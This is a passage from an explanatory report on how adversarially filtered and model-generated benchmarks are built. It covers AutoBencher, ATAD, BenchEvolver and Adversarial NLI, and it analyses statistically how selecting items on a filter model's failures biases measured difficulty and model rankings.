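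GPT-4 Turbo then writes a larger set of new questions, typically 300 to 500, on the winning topic. ArenaBencher, by contrast, reports scores on the same items it selected. If a topic looked hard because its first 50 questions happened to be unusually difficult, the new questions will tend to correct this. However, the researchers report scores for the same 17 models they used to help choose the topic.

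The other main difference is in the answer keys. Li and colleagues give the generator information that the models under test don't receive. For history, economics and science, it writes questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. For maths, it writes each question along with Python code whose output becomes the answer. For other languages, it writes in English first and then uses a translation system.

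Giving the generator Wikipedia articles makes the questions harder and more reliable, because the generator no longer depends on what it learned in training. When the researchers removed the articles from the economics run, the strongest models answered every question correctly and the median model scored 95%.

The table shows the best model's error rate on four kinds of question. The existing questions come from MMLU. For the last row, crowd workers wrote questions on the topics AutoBencher found.

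| Error rate of the best model, % | History | Economics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions | 10.3 | 5.6 | 40.0 |
| AutoBencher without feedback from earlier rounds | 25.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| AutoBencher | 44.0 | 32.1 | 47.5 |
| People writing on AutoBencher's topics | 26.9 | 13.0 | 26.8 |

Feedback from earlier rounds made the questions harder in all three subjects. Comparing them with the crowd workers' questions tests whether the topics themselves are hard or the search found something peculiar to how GPT-4 Turbo writes. In history and economics, the crowd workers' questions were harder than the existing ones but much easier than AutoBencher's. In science, they were easier than both. The topics therefore explain only part of the difficulty.

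Some of the rest may come from the wording. In one published example, the question is what the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter is "below normal", and the listed answer is 2.0 to 2.5% below normal. Someone who hasn't seen the Wikipedia sentence it is based on would struggle to tell what answer is expected.

The gains in difficulty also varied by subject. In maths, the best model's error rate rose from 38.6% on the existing benchmark to 51.4% on AutoBencher's, but on multilingual questions it fell from 60.6% to 11.3%.

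Human checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's answers, ranging from 3% in maths to 7% in history. For the subjects based on Wikipedia, crowd workers checked whether the source article supported the answer. This is easier than judging the answer without a source, and it is possible only because the generator worked from one.

### Computing the answer before writing the question

Two systems from 2026 ground their items further by starting from the answer. *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses a model to alter a working reference solution to a programming problem so that the old approach no longer suffices. The model then writes a harder problem statement and tests to match the new program. For competitive programming, the system checks the program against a slow but simple solver and a set of expected outputs, both produced from the statement alone. A disagreement among them means that the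 statement, the program or one of the checks contains a mistake.

A version that wrote the problem first and checked it afterwards did worse than the full method. Starting from 65 problems, it produced an acceptable harder version of 29, compared with 45 for the full method. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged 79.3% of its accepted problems valid, compared with 97.7% of the full method's.

*DRBENCHER* computes answers by running code on values from public databases. Its questions describe a place, company or other entity without naming it and then ask for a calculation about it. Even when the arithmetic is right, the question may not lead to the listed answer. Annotators found only 268 of 354 questions (76%) valid. The most common faults were outdated or incorrect database entries (30 questions), descriptions that could fit more than one entity (24) and facts that the language model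 had invented or overstated (19). In several biochemistry questions, for instance, the model wrote that an organism "produced" a compound when the database recorded only that the compound was found in it.

### Raising difficulty without losing clarity: ATAD

A program can't compute the answers to many questions about language. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of this kind, such as which sentence does not belong in a paragraph. This problem is trivial if the odd sentence is on a completely different subject, but if the difference is too slight, nobody can say which sentence is wrong.

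ATAD (Agent-Centric Text Anomaly Detection) gives models three roles. A teacher writes problems, an orchestrator judges whether they are valid, and a student attempts them. The teacher begins with an easy problem, and the orchestrator checks that it is well formed and has one clear answer. If the problem fails this check, the orchestrator explains the fault and the teacher tries again. Once a problem passes, the student attempts it.

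If the student fails, the loop ends and the problem goes into the benchmark. If the student succeeds, the orchestrator reads its explanation and suggests how the teacher could make the problem subtler. The orchestrator also checks the harder version, and can have the teacher make it slightly easier if it has become unclear. The loop also ends after a set number of attempts. If the teacher can't produce a valid harder version, the last valid problem goes into the benchmark, even though the student has usually solved it.

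In one example of the orchestrator improving a problem, the teacher wrote a paragraph about philosophy in which all five sentences were true and on topic, and the supposed anomaly was a sentence about Kant's influence. The orchestrator rejected this problem, and the teacher then wrote a paragraph on existentialism with a sentence claiming that Camus based his ideas on quantum mechanics. The new problem has a clearer answer, but solving it requires some knowledge of Camus, while the task was supposed to test whether a solver can spot a sentence that doesn't fit its context.

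Yoa and colleagues built four benchmarks of 700 problems each. For each benchmark, a single model, such as GPT-4o, played all three roles. They tested 12 models on the first and final versions of the problems. Average accuracy across the four benchmarks fell from 77% to 49%, a drop of 28 percentage points, although the text of the paper gives 37.3.

Unlike ArenaBencher, this experiment includes models that took no part in the selection. On the final versions in the benchmark that GPT-4o built, GPT-4o's own accuracy fell by 22 points. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B fell almost as much, by 19 to 21 points.

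GPT-4o still answered 72% of the problems on its own benchmark correctly, even though the loop is supposed to continue until the student fails. Some of these problems must have been added after the teacher ran out of attempts or valid harder versions. GPT-4o may have failed others once and then answered them correctly, since a single failure ended the loop.

The researchers also built a version of the GPT-4o benchmark without the orchestrator. Four strong models scored 65% to 68% on it, compared with 72% to 73% on the version with the orchestrator. The lower scores seem to have come partly from faulty problems. When the same four models reviewed the problems, three of them approved far fewer of the unchecked ones. GPT-4o approved 38% of these, compared with 87% of the problems made with the orchestrator.

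These approval rates also have weaknesses. GPT-4o had been the orchestrator, so it was reviewing problems it had already passed. The reviewers also disagreed widely about the unchecked problems, of which Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 99%. No human ratings are available to show which reviewer was more accurate.

The orchestrator's instructions also became less strict as the problems got harder. The prompt for checking a harder version includes an instruction to "be lenient in your evaluation" and accept minor imperfections, which is absent from the prompt for checking the first, easy version. This leniency probably keeps the loop from stalling, but it lowers the standard for the problems most likely to be ambiguous.

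### One target model or several

A builder who wants to study one model can run the loop against that model alone. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) does this with Llama-3.3-70B. A language model examines problems that Llama consistently fails and proposes which mathematical concepts cause the failures. Another step then generates new problems around those concepts. Llama's accuracy was 77% on the original problems and as low as 45% on the new ones. For someone trying to improve Llama, a weakness that only Llama has is as useful to find as one that other models share.

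A benchmark for comparing models needs more than one scoring model. Using three instead of one made ArenaBencher's items harder for the pool as a whole, lowering average accuracy on GSM8K from 47% to 38%. Alignment also fell by two or three points on all three datasets, so the harder items were slightly more likely to have drifted from the original purpose.

Adding models to the pool does not always help. *BenchEvolver* excludes Claude models from its targets because they did slightly worse on the original problems, and including them could have steered the search towards failures specific to Claude. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before making it harder, so that the next version does not target one agent's one-off error.

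The builder can also look for questions that separate models rather than questions they all fail. *Ask-E* (2026) has a model write questions whose difficulty falls between the abilities of two named models. The best generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in only 44.9% of sessions, and weaker generators mostly wrote questions that were too easy.

*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the program that generates the benchmark. It rewards a version for both a low average score and a large gap between two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. On programming problems, GPT-5.4's score fell from 58.6% on the original set to 29.3% in a late round, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed at about 84%. The score of DeepSeek-V3.1, a held-out model, fell from 73.6% to 39.6%.

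DeepSeek-V3.1's drop in score shows that the new problems were harder for at least one model outside the loop, as well as for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote the problems, may have kept its score because it is the stronger programmer or because it is good at the kind of problems it tends to write. Generating the problems with a different model would help separate these explanations.

### Fixed or adaptive rounds

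ArenaBencher always runs three rounds and AutoBencher eight. A fixed number of rounds makes the compute predictable and gives every item or topic the same number of chances to become harder. But it wastes rounds on items that are already hard enough, and may stop before others are.

ATAD adapts the number of rounds to each problem. *CoDiQ* (2026) sets a limit of eight rounds but can stop earlier. In each round, a model is asked "Can you make it more difficult?", and the system then estimates the new question's difficulty and checks that it is still solvable. Adaptive stopping gives more rounds to items that are still easy, but a rule based on one failure also stops when the student makes a careless mistake. Having the student attempt the problem several times would reduce this but require more computation per round.

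With either approach, scores from different rounds are not directly comparable because the questions have changed. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) develops an agent that writes computer-checked proofs while its practice problems get harder. To make scores comparable, it keeps a fixed test set outside the loop. The agent's success rate on that set rose from 12.7% to 45.1% by the fifteenth generation.

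### What the generator sees from earlier rounds

The simplest generator works without feedback and relies on the filter to find hard items among many independent attempts. Feedback makes the search more efficient. AutoBencher's questions were harder when the generator saw earlier accuracies. *BenchEvolver* produced an acceptable harder version of 45 of its 65 starting problems with feedback, compared with 37 without it. Feedback also raised its share of valid problems from 86.2% to 97.7%.

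The systems give their generators different feedback. AutoBencher's generator receives only topics and accuracies, so it can't copy the wording of an earlier question. ATAD's teacher receives advice based on the student's reasoning. ArenaBencher's generator receives the surviving questions in full, which show what a hard question looked like but not why the models failed. If they failed because the question was confusing, the generator may learn to write confusing questions.

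BenchEvolver also gives its generator the rejected attempts and the reasons for rejecting them, which may help explain the higher share of valid problems. The system records which kinds of change have worked on any of its starting problems. A new problem that uses a kind of change that has already worked elsewhere must bring a larger increase in difficulty to be accepted. Without a rule like this, a generator could keep getting problems accepted by repeating one reliable way to make models fail, and the benchmark could end up testing the same weakness many times.

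## What falling accuracy across rounds shows

If a builder keeps only the items that a filter model answered wrongly, the model's accuracy on those items in that run is zero, whether the items are hard or the model happened to miss easy ones. To learn how hard the remaining items are, the builder needs to test the model on them again in a run that wasn't used to select them. The model's expected accuracy in the new run is between zero and its accuracy on the original pool, depending on how much the items differ in difficulty.

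### Failures that happen by chance

Suppose a builder starts with 1,000 items and a filter model that has an 80% chance of solving each one on every attempt. If the builder keeps only the items the model fails, about 200 remain after the first round, 40 after the second and 8 after the third. The builder has discarded 99% of the pool, but the model failed the 8 remaining items only by chance and still has an 80% chance of solving each one.

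Real items differ in difficulty, and a Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this. It describes quantities between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, a and b, set its shape and give it a mean of a/(a + b). *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) both use it to model how a language model's chance of success varies between problems. Beta(4, 1) has a mean of 0.8, so the model's overall accuracy is again 80%, but its chance of success is above 90% on about a third of the items and below 50% on about 6% of them.

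An item that the model solves with probability p survives k rounds with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Multiplying the Beta(4, 1) curve, which is proportional to p³, by this factor gives the survivors' curve, Beta(4, 1 + k), which has a mean of 4/(5 + k).

| Rounds completed | Items left, all equally hard | Fresh accuracy | Items left, Beta(4, 1) | Fresh accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 80% |
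| 1 | 200 | 80% | 200 | 67% |
| 2 | 40 | 80% | 67 | 57% |
| 3 | 8 | 80% | 29 | 50% |

After one round, a builder who only counts survivors can't tell the two pools apart, because each has 200 items left and the filter model has failed all of them. Running the model on these items again shows the difference. Selection is far from perfect even in the Beta pool, where the model solves about half of the 29 items left after three rounds more often than not.

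A general formula covers both cases. If p has mean m and variance v across the pool, expected accuracy on a fresh attempt after one round is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = m − v/(1 − m).

The fall in accuracy is therefore v/(1 − m), which measures how unevenly difficulty for this model is spread over the pool. It is zero when all items are equally hard. For Beta(4, 1), v is about 0.027 and the fall is 13 points. At the other extreme, a model that always solves 80% of the items and never solves the rest has the largest possible variance for that mean, 0.16, and its fresh accuracy is zero.

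If a builder runs the same filter model in every round, each round after the first is already a fresh attempt at the items that survived the previous one, so only the final set needs an extra run. In the Beta example, the model would solve 80%, 67% and 57% of the items it was given in the three rounds. Small sets make the comparison imprecise. With 29 items, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, too large to distinguish it from 57%.

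Chance failures are common in practice. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, several times on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. In one evaluation it failed 25 of the problems on all 128 attempts. In another 128 attempts it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. Results still varied when the model always chose its most likely next word. Between two such runs on 200 other maths problems, 15 results switched between right and wrong. Most changes of this kind came from the way servers process many requests together.

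Selecting questions on several attempts reduces the problem but does not remove it, so the selected questions still need to be measured separately. Xu and colleagues used eight attempts per problem to pick 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, then measured the model on them with 128 new attempts each. Similarly, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) used ten runs per item to decide which benchmarks to study, then left those runs out of the main analysis.

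### Testing a second model on the survivors

Suppose model B, which also averages 80% on the pool, attempts the items left after each round of filtering on model A's failures. If an item's difficulty for B is unrelated to its difficulty for A, the remaining items are a random sample for B, and it scores 80% after every round. If each item is exactly as hard for B as for A, B scores 67%, 57% and 50% after the three rounds, as A does on fresh attempts.

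Most pairs of models fall somewhere between. Writing q for B's chance of solving an item, B's expected accuracy after one round is

mean(q) − cov(p, q)/(1 − mean(p)),

where cov(p, q), the covariance, is large when A and B tend to find the same items easy and the same items hard. If their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 and vary equally, B's score falls to 73%.

The drop in B's accuracy thus measures how much B tends to fail the same items as A, but it doesn't show why. Both models will nearly always fail an item with a wrong answer key, so such an item raises the covariance just as a hard one does. Filtering on A's failures also makes the comparison between A and B unfair. The two models are equally accurate on the original pool, but if an item's difficulty for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, A scores 13 points lower than B after one round, even though both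 make fresh attempts.

### Reasons for a fall on fresh attempts

After fresh attempts have accounted for chance failures, lower accuracy still has at least five possible explanations. The table lists an observation that would point to each.

| Reason for the fall | What a builder would observe |
|---|---|
| Harder items of the same kind | Held-out models also score lower, with the stronger ones ahead. Experts who solve the items without seeing the key agree with it. |
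| Failures particular to the filter models | Held-out models of similar overall ability score much higher on the survivors than the filter models do on fresh attempts. |
| Wrong answer keys | Experts who work without seeing the key reach a different answer, often the one that strong models gave. |
| Judge error | Grading the same responses again, by hand or with another judge, changes the scores. If the fault lies with a verifying judge, experts find unanswerable items that it admitted. |
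| Drift to a different skill | The mix of skills that the items require has changed. Scores no longer track other tests of the intended skill. |

*MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, calls items "pseudo-hard" when models fail them because of defects in the item. These defects include wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and scoring rules that reject a correct answer over rounding or format. Its examples show why the last column of the table matters more than any score, since a rounding fault and a difficult calculation both produce a row of zeros, and only someone who reads the responses can tell them apart.

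No single observation in the table is enough to explain why accuracy fell. If accuracy also falls among held-out models, the items aren't hard only for the filter models, but the keys could still be wrong, since wrong keys would lower every model's score. Expert agreement with the keys rules out wrong keys but not drift, since an item can have a correct answer and still test something other than what was intended. The causes can also combine. For example, items that drift into an unfamiliar subject are harder for the writer and the judge to check, so they may also contain more errors.

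Some of these checks take much more work than others. Regrading needs only the saved responses, and running a few held-out models usually takes little work. Having experts solve items without the answer key is slow, but a random sample of the surviving items is enough for an estimate. Checking for drift requires someone to label items by the skill they require, in both the original pool and the surviving set, because the evidence is a change in the mix of skills between the two.

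### Adversarial NLI as a case study

Adversarial NLI shows that these explanations are hard to separate after the fact. Nie and colleagues collected it in 2019 using models that are now outdated, but they reported more about each round than most later benchmark builders have. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) still describes its three rounds as being "of increasing difficulty".

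For each passage, a writer received one of three labels (follows, contradicts or neutral) and wrote sentences with that label until the filter model misclassified one or the writer ran out of tries. The writer could see the model's predicted probabilities. Several conditions changed between rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | BERT-Large | A group of RoBERTa models | A retrained group of RoBERTa models |
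| Its training data | SNLI and MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same as round 2, plus round 2 itself |
| Passages | Wikipedia | New Wikipedia passages | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to articles and others |
| Tries allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

MultiNLI is a dataset like SNLI with more varied text, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset. The verified error rate is the share of all sentences written that the filter model misclassified and whose label human verifiers confirmed. Between rounds 1 and 2, this rate fell by more than half and the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4, so the writers had more trouble fooling the new filter.

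Nie and colleagues point out that the error rate measures the quality of the model only if the writers stay equally good and the passages equally difficult. In round 3, for example, the overall rate rose slightly, from 8.1% to 8.6%, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%. The retrained filter was harder to fool on the familiar kind of text, but passages from new sources raised the overall rate.

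The higher limit on tries probably lowered the rate as well. Tries 6 to 10 all went to passages on which the writer had already failed five times. These passages were harder than average to turn into a successful example, so counting the extra tries lowers the success rate even if the model has not improved.

Writers' success rate and later models' accuracy on the finished items measure different things. Nie and colleagues measured this accuracy on test sets of 1,000 items for each of the first two rounds and 1,200 for round 3. The next table gives the results in percent. Guessing would score 33%, because the three labels are equally common.

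| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, filter for round 1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI only | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, filter for round 2 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, filter for round 3 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT, all rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, all rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

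These classifiers give the same answer every time, so rerunning the round 1 filter on its own items would still give a score of zero. For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each try, so only one copy had to get an item wrong. The others could still get it right, but they seldom did. Scores of about 20% suggest that the writers had found weaknesses common to all the copies.

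A score of 20% is also well below chance, since a model that simply found the items too hard would still get about a third of them right. To do worse, a model has to be systematically wrong, which happens when people select items because that model, or a closely related one, misclassifies them. Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern in models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most of these models scored close to chance and the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, but RoBERTa-large, the filter model, scored markedly below it.

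Nie and colleagues conclude that each round is harder than the last for every kind of model, and the scores of the three models trained on all the data support this ordering. From round 1 to round 2, however, BERT's score fell by 9 points, XLNet's by 17 and RoBERTa's by 25. This is the order one would expect if part of the fall came from changing the filter, since selection had lowered BERT's score on round 1 and RoBERTa's on round 2. XLNet was never a filter, so its 17-point fall is the best available estimate of how much harder the items became for models in general. This estimate is rough because the training set contained 45,460 examples from round 2 and only 16,946 from round 1, which may have helped the models on round 2.

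The drop from round 2 to round 3 is less certain. XLNet lost 2.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.1 points, so chance could explain it. BERT and RoBERTa lost between 4 and 5 points, a little more than twice the standard error. Both the filter and the text sources changed between these rounds, so the overall scores can't be used to separate their effects. Scoring the 200 Wikipedia items in the round 3 test set separately would hold the source constant, but the standard error would be about 3.5 points with so few items.

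The kinds of reasoning in the items changed too. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), a linguist labelled 500 items from each round. Numerical reasoning, mostly about dates and ages, appeared in 38% of items in round 1 and 32% in round 2. The figure for round 3 is given as 10% in one place and 17% in another, but either is a sharp fall. The paper suggests that a filter model trained on the round 1 data should get better at numerical items, so writers would turn to something else.

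The change in text sources is a competing explanation for the decline. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and 73% of the round 2 passages contained numbers, compared with 42% in round 3. If the decline happened mainly because the filter learned, most of it should have come between rounds 1 and 2, when the filter first trained on such items and the source stayed the same. Most of it came later, when the source changed, so a large part of the decline was probably due to the passages.

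Wrong labels explain little of the fall in accuracy. Verifiers agreed with the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3, a decline of about 2 points. The linguist flagged only 3% to 4% of items in each round as ambiguous or debatable.

Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa that saw only the written sentence and not the passage, so it could not do the task as intended. It scored 49.7% on round 1, far below the full model's 73.8%, but its 46.3% and 42.8% on rounds 2 and 3 were within 3 points of the full model. On those two rounds, the full model's correct answers may have come largely from patterns in how people phrase the three kinds of sentence. Its fall from 48.9% to 44.4% between rounds 2 and 3 is weak evidence about whether reasoning from the passage became harder, because the model may hardly have been doing it.

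Results by round for later language models are scarce. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the smaller versions performed at chance on all three rounds. On round 3, the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing score. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), no paper announcing a later large language model had reported a test of this kind.

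### Comparing accuracy at matched difficulty

The changes in Adversarial NLI are hard to correct for because writers created new items each round. Correction is sometimes possible when a builder only selects items from a fixed pool. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) does this by comparing accuracy on items of equal difficulty.

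Overall accuracy is an average over difficulty levels:

accuracy = Σ P(h) × A(h),

where P(h) is the share of items at difficulty h and A(h) is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. On a test that is 80% easy it scores 80%. On one that is 80% hard it scores 50%. Neither A(h) has changed, so someone who knows both accuracies and the original mix can calculate the original 80% from the harder test.

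The calculation is valid if the harder test's items at each level are a fair sample of the original items at that level. This condition holds when the builder adds hard items drawn at random from the original pool. If the builder instead writes hard items to fool a model, the condition fails, and we can't recover the original score without knowing exactly how the items at each level changed.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on three datasets of small images. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of a group of earlier models on it, and divided these scores into five bands. They built harder datasets in which half the images were a random sample of the original and half were the hardest of those they had set aside. They trained two kinds of network on the original and harder versions. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in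 ten classes.

| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the original mix | 77.1 | 43.2 |
| Trained and tested on the harder mix | 69.1 | 26.6 |
| Trained on the harder mix, tested on the original | 76.7 | 33.8 |
| Estimate of the row above from results on the harder mix | 76.4 | 33.6 |

Both networks score much lower in the second row, but for different reasons. For the convolutional network, a type designed for images, nearly all of the 8-point fall came from the change in the test, since after training on harder images it was almost as accurate as before on the original mix. The simple network did become worse, losing 9 points on the original mix after training on the harder one. The estimates in the last row correctly distinguish the two cases without using the original test.

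The method failed when the selection changed something besides difficulty. In one version of the harder datasets, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues chose equal numbers of hard images from every class, although some classes have more of them. For the simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the estimate was 78.8% and the true figure was 75.0%.

This suggests a check for language benchmarks as well. If a model's accuracy on fresh attempts is lower for the surviving items than for other items of the same measured difficulty, selection has changed more than the mix of difficulty. Filter-specific failures and drift can both cause this gap. The check is less useful for detecting wrong answer keys when difficulty is measured by how often earlier models failed an item, because an item with a wrong key looks very difficult and is compared with other items that have the same low accuracy.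 Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also stress that the models used to measure difficulty should predate the selection.

Matching can't recover information about items that have been removed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a model that improves substantially over a range of difficulty where the benchmark has few or no questions, so its score barely moves. A test made only of items that survived filtering has this gap among easy items, and could miss a decline there as well as an improvement. In some of Mehrbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on data with few easy images became markedly worse at easy images.

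### What theory predicts about repeated rounds

Builders of benchmarks such as Adversarial NLI also hoped that training on each round's failures would keep producing better models. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask how long that can continue. They analyze models that train on the collected items, so their results don't apply directly to a benchmark that developers use only for testing.

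They assume a fixed target distribution, which represents all the cases that matter, and a perfect classifier that could in principle be found. Each round then has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier whose error rate on the current data is at most ε.
2. Annotators find that classifier's failures on the target distribution. They find all kinds of failure in proportion and label them correctly.
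3. The organiser mixes these failures with the original data and the failures from earlier rounds.

At the end, the classifiers decide by majority vote. The setup generously assumes that annotators never miss or mislabel a failure, as real annotators sometimes do. Any limit that appears under these assumptions is therefore hard to attribute to careless annotation.

Three rounds greatly reduce the error rate. A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. The second classifier was trained on half original data and half failures of the first. If its error rate on that mixture is at most ε, it is wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of the first one's failures. Those failures make up at most ε of the target distribution, so both classifiers are wrong on at most 2ε² of it. The same reasoning gives 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs, for a total of 11ε². If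 ε is 1%, the vote's error rate is at most 0.11%. This assumes that the original data match the target distribution, and the bound grows as they diverge.

More rounds may bring little further improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data and votes, some cases satisfy all the assumptions and still have an error of at least ε²/8. In their construction, every classifier fails on the same small core of items and on a larger region that is new each time. The core is such a small part of each batch of failures that a classifier can get all of it wrong and still meet the ε target, so the combined vote on the core stays wrong however many rounds are run.

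This result describes the worst case, and some sequences of rounds could do much better. To see what typically happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and SNLI with small networks. They kept only items that a base model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero. CIFAR-10 runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly, even with more rounds.

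Running the three-round process three times can bring the error below the ε² limit, to the order of ε³. The organiser gives each repetition the failures of the earlier ones, then takes a majority vote of the three resulting majorities. This takes nine rounds of training instead of three, and the worst-case error is still at least ε³/2.

Incorrect labels make the prospects worse. Suppose a share δ of the target has random labels, and δ is larger than ε. No classifier can do well on those items, so annotators keep finding them among the failures. Shirali and colleagues prove that these items then come to make up at least a fixed share of the collected data for on the order of δ/ε rounds. A model trained on this data may do unexpectedly badly on the correctly labelled items.

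In the theory, a model's score on new failures also doesn't measure its progress. In every round, the annotators return only items that the latest classifier gets wrong, so it scores zero on the new batch, even in the early rounds, when the majority vote's error on the target falls from about ε to the order of ε².

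## Whether the items are hard only for the filter models

To find out whether the selected items are hard only for the filter models, researchers can repeat the selection with different filters and test many models on each resulting set. Phang and colleagues did this in 2021 with 18 language models. Most were encoders, which convert text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing replies, and all are far weaker than current models. The experiment is still useful because every model served as a filter and took every resulting test.

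### Eighteen filter models on four datasets

The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters and included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The four datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA).

Phang and colleagues used their version of AFLite that filters only the test items, and set no limit on how many it could delete in a round. With most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the items. They then retrained all 18 models on the full training set and tested them on the remaining items. They averaged results over several random starts so that a model's low score on items it had helped select would not just reflect the errors of one run.

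Stronger filters produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model filtered it. Chance accuracy is 33%. On the two commonsense tests, scores also fell but mostly stayed far above chance.

The weakest models were a partial exception, as their scores rose slightly when stronger models did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter model keeps items that contradict simple rules of thumb. Weak models rely on those rules, so they score below chance on these items. A strong filter model answers them correctly, which removes them from the benchmark.

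The items were therefore hard for other models too, but the ranking of the 18 models changed from filter to filter, most of all on SNLI and MultiNLI when the filter was strong. On the commonsense tests, models that had done well on the full test still tended to do well, but their exact order varied.

Models did especially badly on tests filtered by the pretrained base model they were built from. All but the weakest fell several places in the rankings, and none rose.

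Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in datasets written by people to fool a model. RoBERTa-large scored below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI for which it had been the filter. AdversarialQA contains reading questions written separately against three models of increasing strength. The questions written against stronger models were harder for all the models tested, and the better models kept their lead. Only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-large were both used as filters and tested on these datasets, so the evidence of bias is weaker than for AFLite.

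### Two explanations for the changed rankings

The rankings might change because each filter distorts the test in its own way. Phang and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that small differences in the number of correct answers can reorder the models when the remaining items are so hard that most models are close to guessing.

After MultiNLI was filtered with the strongest models, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were on average 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained, the standard error of the gap between two models scoring about 40% would be roughly 2.2 points. Many neighbours would then change places on a new sample of equally hard items.

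But chance does not explain why models fell in the ranking when their own base model was the filter. Random reshuffling would have moved some of these models up, particularly those near the bottom, but none rose. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Near-chance scores made the whole ranking unstable, and each filter also put the models most closely related to it at a disadvantage.

The stronger filters also left items on which people disagreed more. Five crowd workers had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI test item, and the datasets included an item if at least three agreed. The items AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement whichever model was the filter, but agreement among the items it kept fell steadily as the filter got stronger.

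A three-to-two vote can mean that an item is difficult, that it is ambiguous or that its label is wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone. Whatever the reason, the comparison between models comes to depend on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human labels for such items and testing whether models can predict the distribution of people's answers.

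### Why models fail the same items

Kazemi and colleagues expected BIG-Bench Extra Hard to be difficult for models other than its two reference models because developers build reasoning models with similar architectures and stages of training. Models also learn from overlapping text, so if that text rarely discusses a subject, or repeats the same mistake about it, many models will do badly on questions about it.

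This overlap helps difficulty carry over to new models, but it can also hide a bias against one family. As an illustration, suppose a model's chance of solving an item is 80% plus three unrelated adjustments: one common to all models, one shared only within a family, and one specific to the model. Their variances across items are 0.015, 0.005 and 0.005, respectively.

If a builder keeps the items that model A fails on a single attempt, the covariance formula from the previous section gives the expected scores on fresh attempts.

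| Model | Score on the pool | Variation shared with A | Score on the selected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the filter | 80% | 0.025 | 67.5% |
| B, same family as A | 80% | 0.020 | 70% |
| C, different family | 80% | 0.015 | 72.5% |

The three models are equally good on the original pool, but selection has put A 5 points behind C. If B is the builder's only held-out model, the bias against A appears to be just 2.5 points. A held-out model from another family gives a better estimate.

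Even C's score falls by 7.5 points. This may be because the items are hard for anyone, including people, because the web text that all three models learned from has gaps, or both. Comparing A, B and C cannot separate these causes, so the builder needs scores from human experts or from a system trained on different material.

### Filter and non-filter scores on two benchmarks from 2025

The difficulty of BIG-Bench Extra Hard largely carried over to other models. Of the 12 that Kazemi and colleagues list in their main results, only two exceeded the 70% limit set for the reference models on any of the 23 tasks. They were o3-mini (high), on five tasks (four according to the paper's text), and DeepSeek R1, on three.

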